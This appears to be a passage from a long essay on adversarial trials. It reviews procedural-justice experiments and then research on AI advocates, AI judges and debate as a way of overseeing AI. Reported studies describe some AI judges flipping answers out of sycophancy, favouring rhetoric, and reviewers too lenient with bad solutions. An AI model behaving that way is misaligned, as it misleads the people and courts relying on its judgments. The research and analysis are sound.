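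Suppose a bank that owns an apartment building sues to evict a tenant who owes $2,400 in rent. She stopped paying because the heating failed in December, and local law lets tenants withhold rent until the landlord repairs such a problem. She has never heard of this law. Like Gideon, she uses her time in court on something irrelevant, the loss of her job. The bank's lawyer has an inspection report confirming the heating failure but does not mention it.

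The tenant needs a lawyer for the same reason the defendant does. Freedman counts the right to a habitable home among the achievements of civil litigation, and he points out that such a right takes effect only through the everyday cases that apply it. But the U.S. Constitution does not generally require the state to pay for a lawyer in civil cases, so many tenants face the landlord's lawyer without one of their own. A judge who asked whether anything was wrong with the apartment would do more for these tenants' rights than a passive judge in an adversary system they can't afford to use.

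The bank is entitled to have a lawyer prove the debt and answer the tenant's arguments. If the lawyer keeps quiet about the report, he isn't protecting the bank's dignity, and he isn't enforcing a right to the rent, because the law lets the tenant withhold it. To defend his silence, he would need to rely on procedural rules that let him keep the report back unless the other side asks for it, and whether those rules are good is the question at issue. If the landlord were a retired couple who lived on the rent, they would have dignity and a story of their own, and the tenant's lawyer would owe them the same restraint that the bank's lawyer owes the tenant.

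Freedman's argument from legal rights supports the most partisanship, since it calls for complete loyalty up to the limit of what the law gives the client. Donagan's principle supports an advocate who speaks for a person but does not lie for her or degrade anyone else. The right to take part requires only a judge who must listen and give reasons, and enough help for the person to be understood. Together, the three arguments make a strong case for a zealous defender when the opponent is the state and the penalty is prison, but a much weaker case for leaving the evidence to the parties in a lawsuit between a bank and its tenant.

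## Experiments on voice, control and perceived fairness

The philosophers' arguments don't depend on how litigants feel, because a court can injure people's dignity without their noticing. But if a loyal advocate and a real hearing matter as much as Luban and Solum think, we would expect most people to want them. Thibaut and Walker's group began testing what people want in the early 1970s, and far more researchers have followed up this work than their experiments on evidence. MacCoun (2005) notes in the review *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that by early 2005, one database of psychology research listed almost 700 articles with "procedural justice" in their abstracts.

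### Trials for business espionage

In one experiment, the team accused students of illegal business espionage. It let some believe they were guilty and others believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing either way. Each student then went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial and was found guilty or not guilty, while other students watched. Diamond and Zeisel report that both the accused and the observers favored the adversarial trial.

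In *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts of interest*, Lind, Kurtz, Musante and colleagues (1980) studied 111 male students who all knew they were innocent. These students also rated the adversarial trial as fairer and its verdict as more accurate and less biased, although the experimenters, not the evidence, had determined who would be found guilty. Participants can therefore believe a procedure is more accurate when it isn't.

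*Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes of Adjudication* (LaTour, 1978) tested which features of the adversarial trial people liked. The experiment put 99 male students, who all thought they were innocent, on trial under four procedures while another 124 students watched. Each procedure after the first added one feature to the one before. The table shows how each group's satisfaction with the procedure changed. For the accused, each change is measured against the procedure with a single investigator.

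| Procedure | Feature added | Accused students | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator | – | – | – |
| Two investigators | A second attorney | No significant gain | Significant gain |
| Assigned advocates | An attorney on the defendant's side | No significant gain | No further gain |
| Chosen advocate | The defendant picks his attorney | Significant gain | No further gain |

Diamond and Zeisel describe the same research a little differently, saying that each feature raised the accused's satisfaction by the same amount. Both accounts can be right if each feature helped slightly but only the three together made a difference large enough to detect with about 25 defendants per procedure.

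Observers were satisfied with two attorneys, whoever those attorneys worked for. The accused also wanted an attorney who was on their side and whom they had chosen. American defendants who can't afford a lawyer usually take the one the court assigns, so their situation matches the third row of the table. If LaTour's result applies to them, the public may be satisfied with trials that the defendants find little better than an official inquiry.

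### Students in four countries and behind a veil

To test whether American students preferred adversarial trials only because they grew up with them, the team offered students in the United States, England, France and Germany a choice among several ways of presenting evidence, from an inquisitorial procedure to an adversarial one. All four groups preferred the adversarial one. Diamond and Zeisel, who were otherwise critical, found the French and German preference impressive. MacCoun adds that the American version avoided words such as "lawyer" and "judge," so people could not pick a system just because they knew its vocabulary.

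The result is weaker evidence about real courts, because some of the inquisitorial procedures the team tested were closer to parodies of real ones. A German student who rejected such a procedure was not rejecting German trials. Diamond and Zeisel also wondered whether college students are less willing than other adults to give power to an official.

Another experiment was based on the philosopher John Rawls's proposal to judge principles of justice by what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance," without knowing their own advantages and disadvantages. The researchers told some students which side of a dispute they would be on and didn't tell others. Students on both sides preferred the adversarial procedure, and so did those who didn't know their side.

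The preference therefore did not come only from whichever side expected to gain. But the students knew much more than Rawls would have allowed. Someone who might turn out to be a tenant without a lawyer, facing a bank with one, has a reason to want an active judge. The students lacked that reason because they knew only that they might be on either side of a fairly matched dispute.

The team also varied how active the judge was within an adversarial trial. They expected an active judge to make the parties feel less in control, but the judge's activity did not change how just the parties thought the trial was. This fits later studies that MacCoun cites, in which people rated inquisitorial-style procedures more favorably when given a chance to speak. People may therefore prefer adversarial trials largely because they want to be heard, and a judge who leads the questioning can also give them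 that chance.

### Control over the evidence and over the outcome

Thibaut and Walker attributed the preference for adversarial procedure to process control, which adversarial courts leave mostly to the parties. Two neighbors who bargain over a fence control both the process and the decision. If they go to a mediator, they give up some control over the discussion but can still refuse any deal.

In its first study, the team examined when people want someone else to decide a dispute. Students were more willing to hand the decision to a third party when time was short, when a standard for resolving it existed and when their interests clashed. Diamond and Zeisel object that the rules prohibited compromise, which is how most lawsuits end. Without that option, the students had little choice but to want a third party to decide.

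To learn which kind of control makes a procedure feel fair, Lind and two colleagues varied the two separately in a 1983 experiment. They let some disputants present their own evidence and gave some the power to reject the decision. Those who could present evidence found the procedure fairer whether or not they could reject the result. Decision control appeared to matter more in *The effects of participation and feedback favorability on perceptions of fairness*, an experiment with five-person teams. Forms of participation that included control over the team's decision tended to improve perceived fairness, at least when the team heard that it had done well. Teammates may be more likely than litigants to expect a share in the decision.

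In 1977, the psychologist Robert Folger extended the idea beyond the courtroom by studying how people react to the way someone else divides up rewards. He used "voice" for what Thibaut and Walker had called process control. According to Bobocel and Gosse's history *Procedural Justice* (2015), he and three colleagues then named the "fair process effect," the greater satisfaction people feel after having a voice in a decision. The finding that people judge a procedure fairer when they could state their view before the decision is now usually called the voice effect.

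Folger's research also pointed to the opposite possibility, called the frustration effect. A worker who complains about unfair pay and gets the same pay again may be angrier than one who was never asked, especially if her coworkers agree that the pay is unfair. In their 1979 experiment, Folger and his colleagues found that people changed their view of how fair an allocation was when they learned what their peers thought of it. A convicted man may likewise leave court feeling that the judge heard him out, then change his mind when his cellmate tells him what sentences others received for the same offense.

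*Action or opportunity* reports an experiment with 100 undergraduates in which having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. This resembles Solum's view that a court owes people a real chance to be heard, whether or not they use it.

### Speaking when the decision is final

Thibaut and Walker assumed that people want process control because it helps them get a fair result. In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this by asking people for their opinion when it could no longer affect the result. MacCoun calls the experiment remarkable and describes it in detail.

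Students did a work task for which the experimenter set the workload. One group had no chance to comment. The experimenter proposed a demanding schedule to a second group, asked for their opinions, and then announced a schedule closer to what they wanted. He told the third group that his decision was final but he would welcome their comments. After listening, he repeated the decision in what the researchers called "a calm and reassuring tone."

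The second group found the procedure fairest. The experimenter had told the third group plainly that nothing they said would change anything, but they still found the procedure significantly fairer than the students who never got to speak did. This is hard to explain if people value voice only for its influence.

Influence may still matter, however. The students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure higher than those who spoke after it. Those who spoke after it still felt more in control than those who never spoke, and perceived control accounted for some of the increase in perceived fairness, but not all. Other researchers have found that people in such experiments often suspect their comments might make a difference, whatever the experimenter says.

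### Influence or respect

In the late 1980s, Lind and the psychologist Tom Tyler proposed a different explanation. In their view, people depend on groups that can help or exclude them, so they look for signs of where they stand. A judge who listens politely shows a person that she is a full member of the community, and she values this even if she loses. Lind and Tyler thought people especially notice whether the person in charge is neutral, can be trusted and treats them with respect.

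The two explanations make different predictions. If people value voice for its influence, those who speak should expect better results, and those expectations should explain why they consider the procedure fair. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) tested this. The experimenters gave 129 students five minutes to think of uses for a cardboard box, and promised $5 to the half a judge found most creative. Some students could then explain in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The experimenters told the others that participants normally got this chance, but that they would write about their hometowns instead.

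Students who could argue their case were more confident of winning than those who could not, by about half a standard deviation, even though half would win whatever anyone wrote. They also rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.88 on an eight-point scale compared with 6.48. But students' confidence of winning was barely correlated with how fair they thought the procedure was, at 0.035, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

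In a second experiment with 355 people, Hildreth and colleagues added a group who wrote about their hometowns and were not told that anyone got to explain their ideas. They also asked participants how valued the session made them feel.

| Average rating (1–8) | Had voice | Voice never mentioned | Voice openly denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 6.58 | 6.28 | 6.09 |
| Feeling valued | 5.63 | 5.49 | 5.23 |
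| Overall reaction to the session | 6.02 | 5.77 | 5.70 |

Perceived fairness correlated at 0.67 with feeling valued but only 0.12 with expecting to win, which favors Lind and Tyler's explanation. The 0.67 is probably inflated, though, because one of the fairness questions was how fairly people had been treated, which is close to asking whether they felt valued.

Feeling valued explained the voice effect only when the comparison group had heard that others normally got to speak. This fits Solum's view that exclusion insults only people who had a right to take part. If he is right, a silent role could offend defendants much more in a country where everyone expects to testify than in one where nobody does.

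MacCoun cites other studies that support the explanation based on respect, in which fair procedures had stronger effects on people who identified with the group or had a strong need to belong. But influence matters more when people choose a procedure than when they look back on one. Tyler, Yuen Huo and Lind found in 1999 that before a decision, people preferred whichever procedure seemed likely to get them the best result, while afterward they judged it by how they had been treated. People may emphasize treatment afterward partly to help themselves accept a result they can no longer change.

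The voice effect is also modest in the experiments by Hildreth and colleagues, at about a third of a standard deviation. In the second experiment, winners and losers differed in their overall reaction by 0.66 points, roughly twice the gap between people who had a voice and people who didn't.

### Fairer but less accurate

Sevier's later work, which found that Americans expected more truth from an inquisitorial court and more justice from an adversarial one, built on two earlier studies. Sevier (2014) reports in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* that people thought the inquisitorial system produced more truth and less justice than the adversarial system. They also thought the adversarial system produced more justice than truth, and the inquisitorial system more truth than justice. This held for both civil and criminal disputes.

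This conflicts with the 1980 experiment, in which students who had been through an adversarial trial thought its verdict was more accurate. One possible reason is that people who go through a trial with an advocate see their own evidence being heard, while people who compare two systems without taking part in either remember that lawyers are paid to win. Neither group could check which procedure was more accurate.

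In a second study, Sevier tested how winning or losing changed these opinions. Judgments of how much truth and justice the adversarial system provided depended heavily on the outcome, but judgments of the inquisitorial system did not. This is a problem for the argument that adversarial trials help losers accept defeat. That argument relies on a fair procedure mattering most to people who get a bad result, as it did across 45 studies that MacCoun cites. Sevier's finding suggests that party control of the evidence may not be the kind of fairness that has this effect. A litigant who ran her own case and lost may blame the contest, her lawyer or the other side's lawyer.

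In three other experiments, Sevier found that the public sees a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The experiments were about "trapdoor" rules, which let in evidence that other rules would keep out. Scholars have defended these rules as a way to make verdicts more accurate, but the public thought they made trials less fair and verdicts no more accurate. However, people may not think the trade-off is unavoidable. In *Redesigning the Science Court*, another 2014 article, Sevier proposed a tribunal with both adversarial and inquisitorial features, and litigants in his experiments preferred it to other designs.

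### Car accidents, arbitration and prison terms

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence that people want a hearing comes from New Jersey. In the 1980s, the state tried to save court time by sending car accident claims of up to $15,000 to arbitration, with a short, informal hearing and a decision that either side could reject. Cases took longer to finish. Arbitration replaced few trials, because few cases had ever gone to trial, but the share of cases settled privately fell from 92 to 45 percent. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money.

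These people put up with delay to get a hearing, which is better evidence than a rating on a questionnaire. But they were satisfied with a simple hearing before an arbitrator, so their behavior doesn't show that they wanted partisan control of the evidence or elaborate cross-examination.

In a study of arbitration in American federal courts, the parties' willingness to accept the arbitrator's decision depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was (a coefficient of 0.47) than on the size of the award (0.20). Each coefficient is the expected change in acceptance, in standard deviations, when that factor rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same. Tyler and his colleagues also found that criminal defendants, including some with long prison sentences, thought better of the authorities if they considered the process fair and the decision-makers honest.

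In Tyler and Huo's survey of Californians about their encounters with legal authorities, trust in those authorities and fair treatment were more strongly linked to accepting the outcome than to complying with it. The coefficients for trust and fair treatment were 0.46 and 0.32 for acceptance, but only 0.12 and 0.06 for compliance. Most of this field research is also correlational, and someone may decide that the judge was polite because they already think the verdict is right.

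A fair procedure also does not make a result seem fair to people who are sure it is wrong. The psychologists Linda Skitka and David Houston described criminal trials to people and told some of them that other evidence proved the defendant innocent. Those people thought a conviction was unfair no matter how well the court had conducted the trial. In real cases the public seldom has such evidence, so people can go on believing a wrongful conviction was fair until a DNA test or a confession shows that the defendant was innocent.

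### Where the effects are weaker

Later studies in Canada and the Netherlands also found a preference for adversarial procedures, though MacCoun mentions one cross-cultural comparison that didn't fit the pattern. Support is weaker in East Asia. Kwok Leung and Lind found Hong Kong Chinese students less favorable to adversarial procedure than Americans, and people in Asian countries tend to split their support between adversarial hearings and mediation. A public contest is harder on people who highly value harmony or who have to go on living next door to their opponent.

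The wish to be heard seems to be more widely shared across cultures than the preference for adversarial trials, but it also varies. The voice effect is stronger among people who don't accept that the powerful may be aloof, an attitude more common in the United States and Germany than in China or Mexico. In a study of union members' disputes with their supervisors, fair treatment made most workers more willing to accept the supervisor's decision, but not those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. If people value respect as a sign of membership, it will mean less to those who don't want to belong. Courts often deal with such people, and politeness alone may not persuade them to accept a decision.

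### The judge in the empty courtroom

MacCoun accepts that people all over the world care how authorities treat them, but he finds this partly troubling because an authority that can satisfy people by listening to them may not need to give them anything else. He describes an injury case in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse it because she wanted a court to hear her. The judge robed as if for a trial and had her testify from the witness chair, with nobody else in the courtroom. After telling her story, she accepted the settlement.

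On another occasion, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer customers would contest the company's decisions. Lind, Kanfer and Earley had warned of such uses. The students in their experiment found the procedure fairer even though the experimenter told them that his decision was final. An official who hides that he has already decided should find it even easier to make people think a procedure is fair.

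Critics have called this effect false consciousness, a Marxist term for people's failure to see how the system they live under works against them. MacCoun is uneasy about scholars who tell other people what they ought to resent, and he proposes checking particular beliefs instead. Researchers can ask people whether they think speaking changed the result, and then find out whether it did. In the experiment by Hildreth and colleagues, for example, students who argued for their ideas were more confident than those who didn't, though both groups had the same chance of winning.

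The woman in the courtroom may have gone home content, but that doesn't settle whether the judge respected her dignity, because she would have been just as content if he had deceived her. She could have turned the settlement down, so she had more power than the students whose workload was already final. The judge may have done her a kindness if she understood that he was only listening. But if the robe and the witness chair made her think he was deciding her case, he deceived her, and the hearing was a sham of the kind Solum describes.

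A litigant's dissatisfaction is also a poor test of whether the court heard him. A judge might let a man call every witness he wants, consider each of his arguments, explain in writing why they fail and convict him, and the man may still feel humiliated. The claim that partisan advocacy protects dignity is about what a court owes people, so no survey of litigants can prove or refute it. A court can still use such surveys to learn which of its practices people experience as insults, such as letting a man know that others usually get to speak and then telling him that he won't.

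## Whether opposed AI advocates help a judge find the truth

A court can make people feel heard and still get the facts wrong. The truth-finding defense relies on claims about human lawyers, such as the claim that they work harder when they want to win. These claims may not hold for AI advocates, which are AI systems that prepare or argue one party's case.

### Which premises change

The premise about effort matters much less for AI systems. In the land dispute based on Dewatripont and Tirole's model, a single investigator who searched for both sides earned 4 more than her searches cost. That excess is proportional to the cost of a search, so if an AI system can search for 0.01 instead of 1, the excess falls to 0.04, which is too small to justify hiring two advocates. A court could also instruct one system to search the whole file for both parties, without rewarding it for winning. Effort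 still matters for evidence outside the file, since somebody has to find the taxi driver who saw the end of the tavern fight and persuade him to testify.

Making search easier doesn't make advocates more candid. A party that could once afford three expert opinions might have a model draft three hundred analyses and show the court only the one that helps its case most.

AI could make the two sides' resources more equal, because a public defender and a prosecutor can use the same model. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) built simulated US Supreme Court justices for lawyers to practice with, partly hoping to narrow the gap between rich and poor litigants. But if lawyers win more cases with better models, a party that can afford the best one gains an advantage unrelated to the merits.

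### How much the decision depends on the advocate

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured this advantage using 15 real appeals that had split the human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Each model wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, and together they produced 1,200.

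Suttle and Lillis then tested 20 judge configurations, mostly pairs of the same or similar models with more and less reasoning. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates. The judges made about 24,000 decisions in total.

The advocates argued for randomly chosen sides, so if their skill made no difference, each would win about half the time. Persuadability is how far a judge's decisions depart from that even split. For one pair of advocates, the formula is

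p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of cases each advocate wins and n is the number of cases between them. If one advocate wins 80 of 100 cases, p₂ is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.30, which is how far its 80 percent win rate exceeds 50 percent. To combine several pairs, Suttle and Lillis add up the differences and divide by twice the total number of cases. If a second pair splits its 100 cases 55 to 45, the combined figure is (60 + 10)/400, or 0.175. The stronger advocate in each pair then wins 67.5 percent of the time on average.

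In the experiment, stronger advocates typically won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

These figures measure how much the judge's decisions depended on the advocate, not whether they were correct. The appeals were hard enough to divide experienced judges and have no known correct answer. A stronger advocate may have won by raising a good point that the judge would otherwise have missed, or by making a bad point sound convincing. A judge that decided by tossing a coin would score zero for persuadability, so a low score isn't necessarily good either.

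Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to tell an independent judge from a random one. In the first, they swapped the order of the two sides. In the second, they had the judge decide from the facts alone, then showed it a single argument for the opposite result, written by GPT-5.1. The table gives the results for five of the judges.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Decision changes when the order is swapped | Answer changes after a one-sided argument | Same, with the judge's earlier answer shown |
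|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek chat model | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

The columns after the first suggest that GPT-5-nano could hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one, even though it seems the most independent judge in the first. Swapping the order changed its decision more often than tossing a coin would have. Across all 20 judges, the swap changed between 11 and 58 percent of decisions. A court that used one of these judges could run each case in both orders and treat a change in the result as a warning.

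The one-sided test gives a new reason to hear both parties. Fuller worried that a judge would hold on to an early theory, but many of these judges gave up their first answer once anyone argued against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answer when it saw only the argument, but it did so in 55 percent of cases when the prompt also contained its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. A judge has no single user to agree with when it hears two opposed parties.

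They also tried to separate legal content from rhetoric. In one test, they gave an advocate a summary of the arguments made in the real appeal and matched it against the same model without the summary. The advocate with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, but only 51 to 68 percent of the time. In another test, the choice of advocate usually mattered less in Irish cases than in American ones, which suggests that legal content plays some part, because models probably know less Irish law.

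Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive, as the AI judges did. But the AI judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last and neither graduate did, so the AI judges were probably responding to something the graduates didn't value. The AI judges also differed from one another. All four Qwen judges favored the advocate that made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the one that made fewer. A party that knew which model would judge its case could tailor its argument to that model.

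Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so their results can't show whether human judges depend less on the lawyers' skill.

### Debates with a known correct answer

Most of the experiments that can measure accuracy come from research on supervising AI. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker system decides between them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes the results from 2024 as showing that debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see, but did little when the judge had all the information.

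Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known facts about science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, with three short turns each. The judges chose which statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterward. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. The AI judges in the table were not given any such view.

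| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvements for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's decline. People who questioned a single adviser instead did not improve (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). The adviser had to argue for whichever statement the researchers assigned, true or false, so this is a weak comparison for debate. The people who read debates finished only modestly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

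A court with access to Claude Opus 4.5 could ask it for a neutral answer, using as much computing as a debate's six speeches. Comparing debate with a one-sided adviser does not show whether debate would work better than this neutral answer.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It used 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. A weaker model then judged between them under several arrangements.

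| Basis for the decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| The judge's own answer, without help | 19.6% |
| Debate in which each expert had to defend its answer | 49.2% |
| Independent reports from the two experts | 57.0% |
| Discussion in which the experts could change their answers | 62.1% |
| The answer of the more accurate expert in each pair | 64.6% |

Debate greatly improved on the judge's own answers, but choosing at random between the two experts would have been right half the time. The independent reports did better than the debate, and the comparison is reasonable because both took the same number of turns. The last row shows that a single answer from the better model would have beaten every arrangement on average, using a fraction of the computing, but a court would need to know which model was better.

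The discussion did well because the experts shared an interest in the truth and could give in, as Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict. But it left the judge little to check. The experts agreed on at least 96 percent of the questions, and the judge almost always accepted their answer, even when it was wrong. Judges that were stronger to begin with did about three or four percentage points better with debate, so opposed argument may be more useful to a judge that can follow it.

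Elasky and colleagues tested a looser kind of opposition. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and another copy reviewed it and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of models, it judged better with the review than with the proposer's case alone. The gain was 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions.

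In the other two pairings, the reviewer was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a review to read. In one pairing, the judge checked the solution in 67 to 82 percent of the sampled correct decisions without a reviewer, but in only 16 to 31 percent with a reviewer. It tended to summarize the reviewer's objection as testimony instead of checking whether it was correct.

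On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried using the extra computing for a second one-sided adviser, but this did not help as much as a reviewer did. They did not compare the reviewer with a neutral one, but a reviewer that is free to agree is already close to neutral. Nearly all the benefit came from the reviewer's first critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing. These results support having someone independent check an answer more than assigning someone to attack it.

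Both sides have the same evidence in all these 2026 experiments, so the experiments can't test the advantage that Block and his colleagues found when a party knew what to ask about.

### Simulated courts

Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, had GPT-5-mini play a plaintiff arguing for "yes," a defendant arguing for "no," and a judge. They compared this setup with a single use of the same model on 1,250 questions. Most were legal questions, such as those from law exams or about privacy policies.

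The court used the model four times per question but was not significantly more accurate than the single model. When their answers differed, the court was right 47 percent of the time and the single model 53 percent. Giving the single model as much computing as the court is unlikely to strengthen the case for opposed agents. But the two methods failed on different questions, so a human judge could use their disagreements to decide where to look more closely.

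For example, one question was whether a privacy policy that covered "geolocation data" also covered a phone's WiFi location. The single model answered no because the policy didn't mention WiFi. The plaintiff and defendant argued over the literal and practical readings, and the judge reached the right answer. Opposed advocates seem most useful when a text has two plausible readings and a single reader might stop at the first.

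A more elaborate simulation appears to do better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, simulated all five stages of a Chinese criminal trial, with a prosecutor, a defense attorney, a defendant and a judge. They tested the system on 200 real cases, with and without the simulated trial.

| Match with the real court's decision | Without the trial | With the trial |
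|---|---|---|
| Prison term in the right legal range | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Whether to grant probation | 50.5% | 73.0% |
| Whether to impose a fine | 68.0% | 83.5% |

Answers were scored against the sentence the real court gave, so the simulated trial may have made the system better at imitating Chinese judges without making it better at finding facts. It also used much more computing than direct prediction. Simpler court simulations built on the same model did not consistently beat the model alone, so opposed roles are not enough by themselves. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes other multi-agent systems that also improved predictions of court judgments.

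*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives opposed agents a narrower role. A prosecution agent and a defense agent extract facts from the same case and propose laws that might apply. A logic program then checks whether the facts satisfy each law's conditions. The paper reports better verdicts and less sensitivity to irrelevant details, such as a defendant's wealth. The design keeps the benefit of two motivated readers while making eloquence much less important. It still depends on the agents describing the facts correctly, because a logic program can't detect whether a witness lied.

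### Keeping AI advocates opposed

A human lawyer who argued for the other side would soon lose her client, but something else has to keep AI advocates opposed. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which models trained on human feedback often refused to argue for wrong answers. Carro and colleagues feared that their debaters, which had been trained to be truthful, would end up defending the same position in different words, so they required each debater to stay consistent with a broader view. For example, a debater defending a false statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue as though such aircraft had never existed.

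An AI judge might not notice if one advocate stopped opposing the other. Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues tested whether their simulated Supreme Court justices would object when an advocate conceded and began arguing for the other side. They expected a real justice to object, but report that the models were often too agreeable.

If a model always knew what was false, its refusal to defend falsehoods would help the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that the better-informed side would also have an advantage. But if two copies of a model share a mistaken belief, the copy assigned to defend the truth will probably be less persuasive.

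### When both advocates make the same mistake

Suppose each of two advocates misreads a certain kind of contract clause 20 percent of the time, and the judge gets it right if either advocate does. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the clause in only 4 percent of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both misread it in 20 percent. In general, when each errs with probability m and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both err is

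m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the chance is 12 percent, three times what it would be for independent advocates.

Copies of a model can still catch some of each other's mistakes, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. The models that Elasky and colleagues used as proposers and reviewers solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems on their own, but correctly judged 76 to 91 percent of proposed solutions. When a reviewer was wrong, it had usually approved a bad solution rather than rejected a good one. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could reviewers that were simply too lenient.

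More direct evidence comes from panels of judges. Carro and colleagues had groups of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it, with some of the judges instructed to hold a false belief about the topic. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different judges from 58 to 64 percent. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 51 to 48 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. In the panels of copies, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority, but in the mixed panels they gave it up less often. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the difference may not come only from using different models. The study tested judges rather than advocates, so it is only indirect evidence about copies arguing against each other.

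Using different models for the two sides should reduce shared mistakes, but it brings back the inequality that Suttle and Lillis measured, because one model will usually be the better advocate. A court could deal with this by hearing each case twice, with the models switching sides the second time. If a different party wins the second time, the result probably depended on which model argued for which party. If the same party wins both times, the result did not depend on the models' assignment, although both models and the judge may still have missed the same fact.

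## Whether AI advocates and AI judges can give people a fair hearing

Even if AI advocates and an AI judge got every case right, the losing party might feel that nobody had listened to her. Psychologists can use ratings and surveys to find out whether people feel this way, which is a separate question from whether the court gave them what dignity requires. Most psychological research on AI in court is about judges rather than advocates.

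### A hearing before an algorithm

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories in which John Smith loses his case before either a human or an algorithm. John is denied a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, is denied bail on a drug charge, or gets the maximum sentence of 15 years for manslaughter after a bank teller he is robbing dies of a heart attack. All the stories described the decision-maker as highly competent.

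In some versions, John had a hearing. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. The versions also differed in how easy the decision was to understand. Its reasoning either followed a flowchart that anyone could rerun with different facts or was too complex to describe simply.

On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points lower with the algorithm than with the human. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised the rating by about 0.3 points. The gap between human and algorithm did not differ significantly among the three stories, although one was about a camera and another about years in prison.

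A second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. The table shows the average fairness ratings.

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

People still rated the algorithm with a hearing below the human without one. But an understandable decision added about as much as a hearing did, and together they added 0.58 points, the same as the overall gap. An algorithm with both therefore scored about as well as a human with neither. That is a low standard, because a human judge can also hold a hearing and explain her decision. The comparison is more relevant where human officials now decide on paper and explain little, as with the disability claimant who gets a one-line refusal.

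Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia conclude that people don't regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless. People may still value it less than a hearing before a human. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points before a human and 0.13 before an algorithm, and in the second it added 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the hearing added less before the algorithm in both experiments.

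The researchers also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. Beliefs about accuracy explained 29 percent of the gap, and beliefs about thoroughness explained 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John had a good opportunity to make his case explained only 2 percent. People seem to have doubted the algorithm's competence more than its ability to listen, even though the story described it as accurate. If so, the gap could shrink as AI systems improve and people see the results. But these percentages assume that no unmeasured trait of the participants affected both their beliefs and their fairness ratings, a strong assumption that can't be confirmed with the data.

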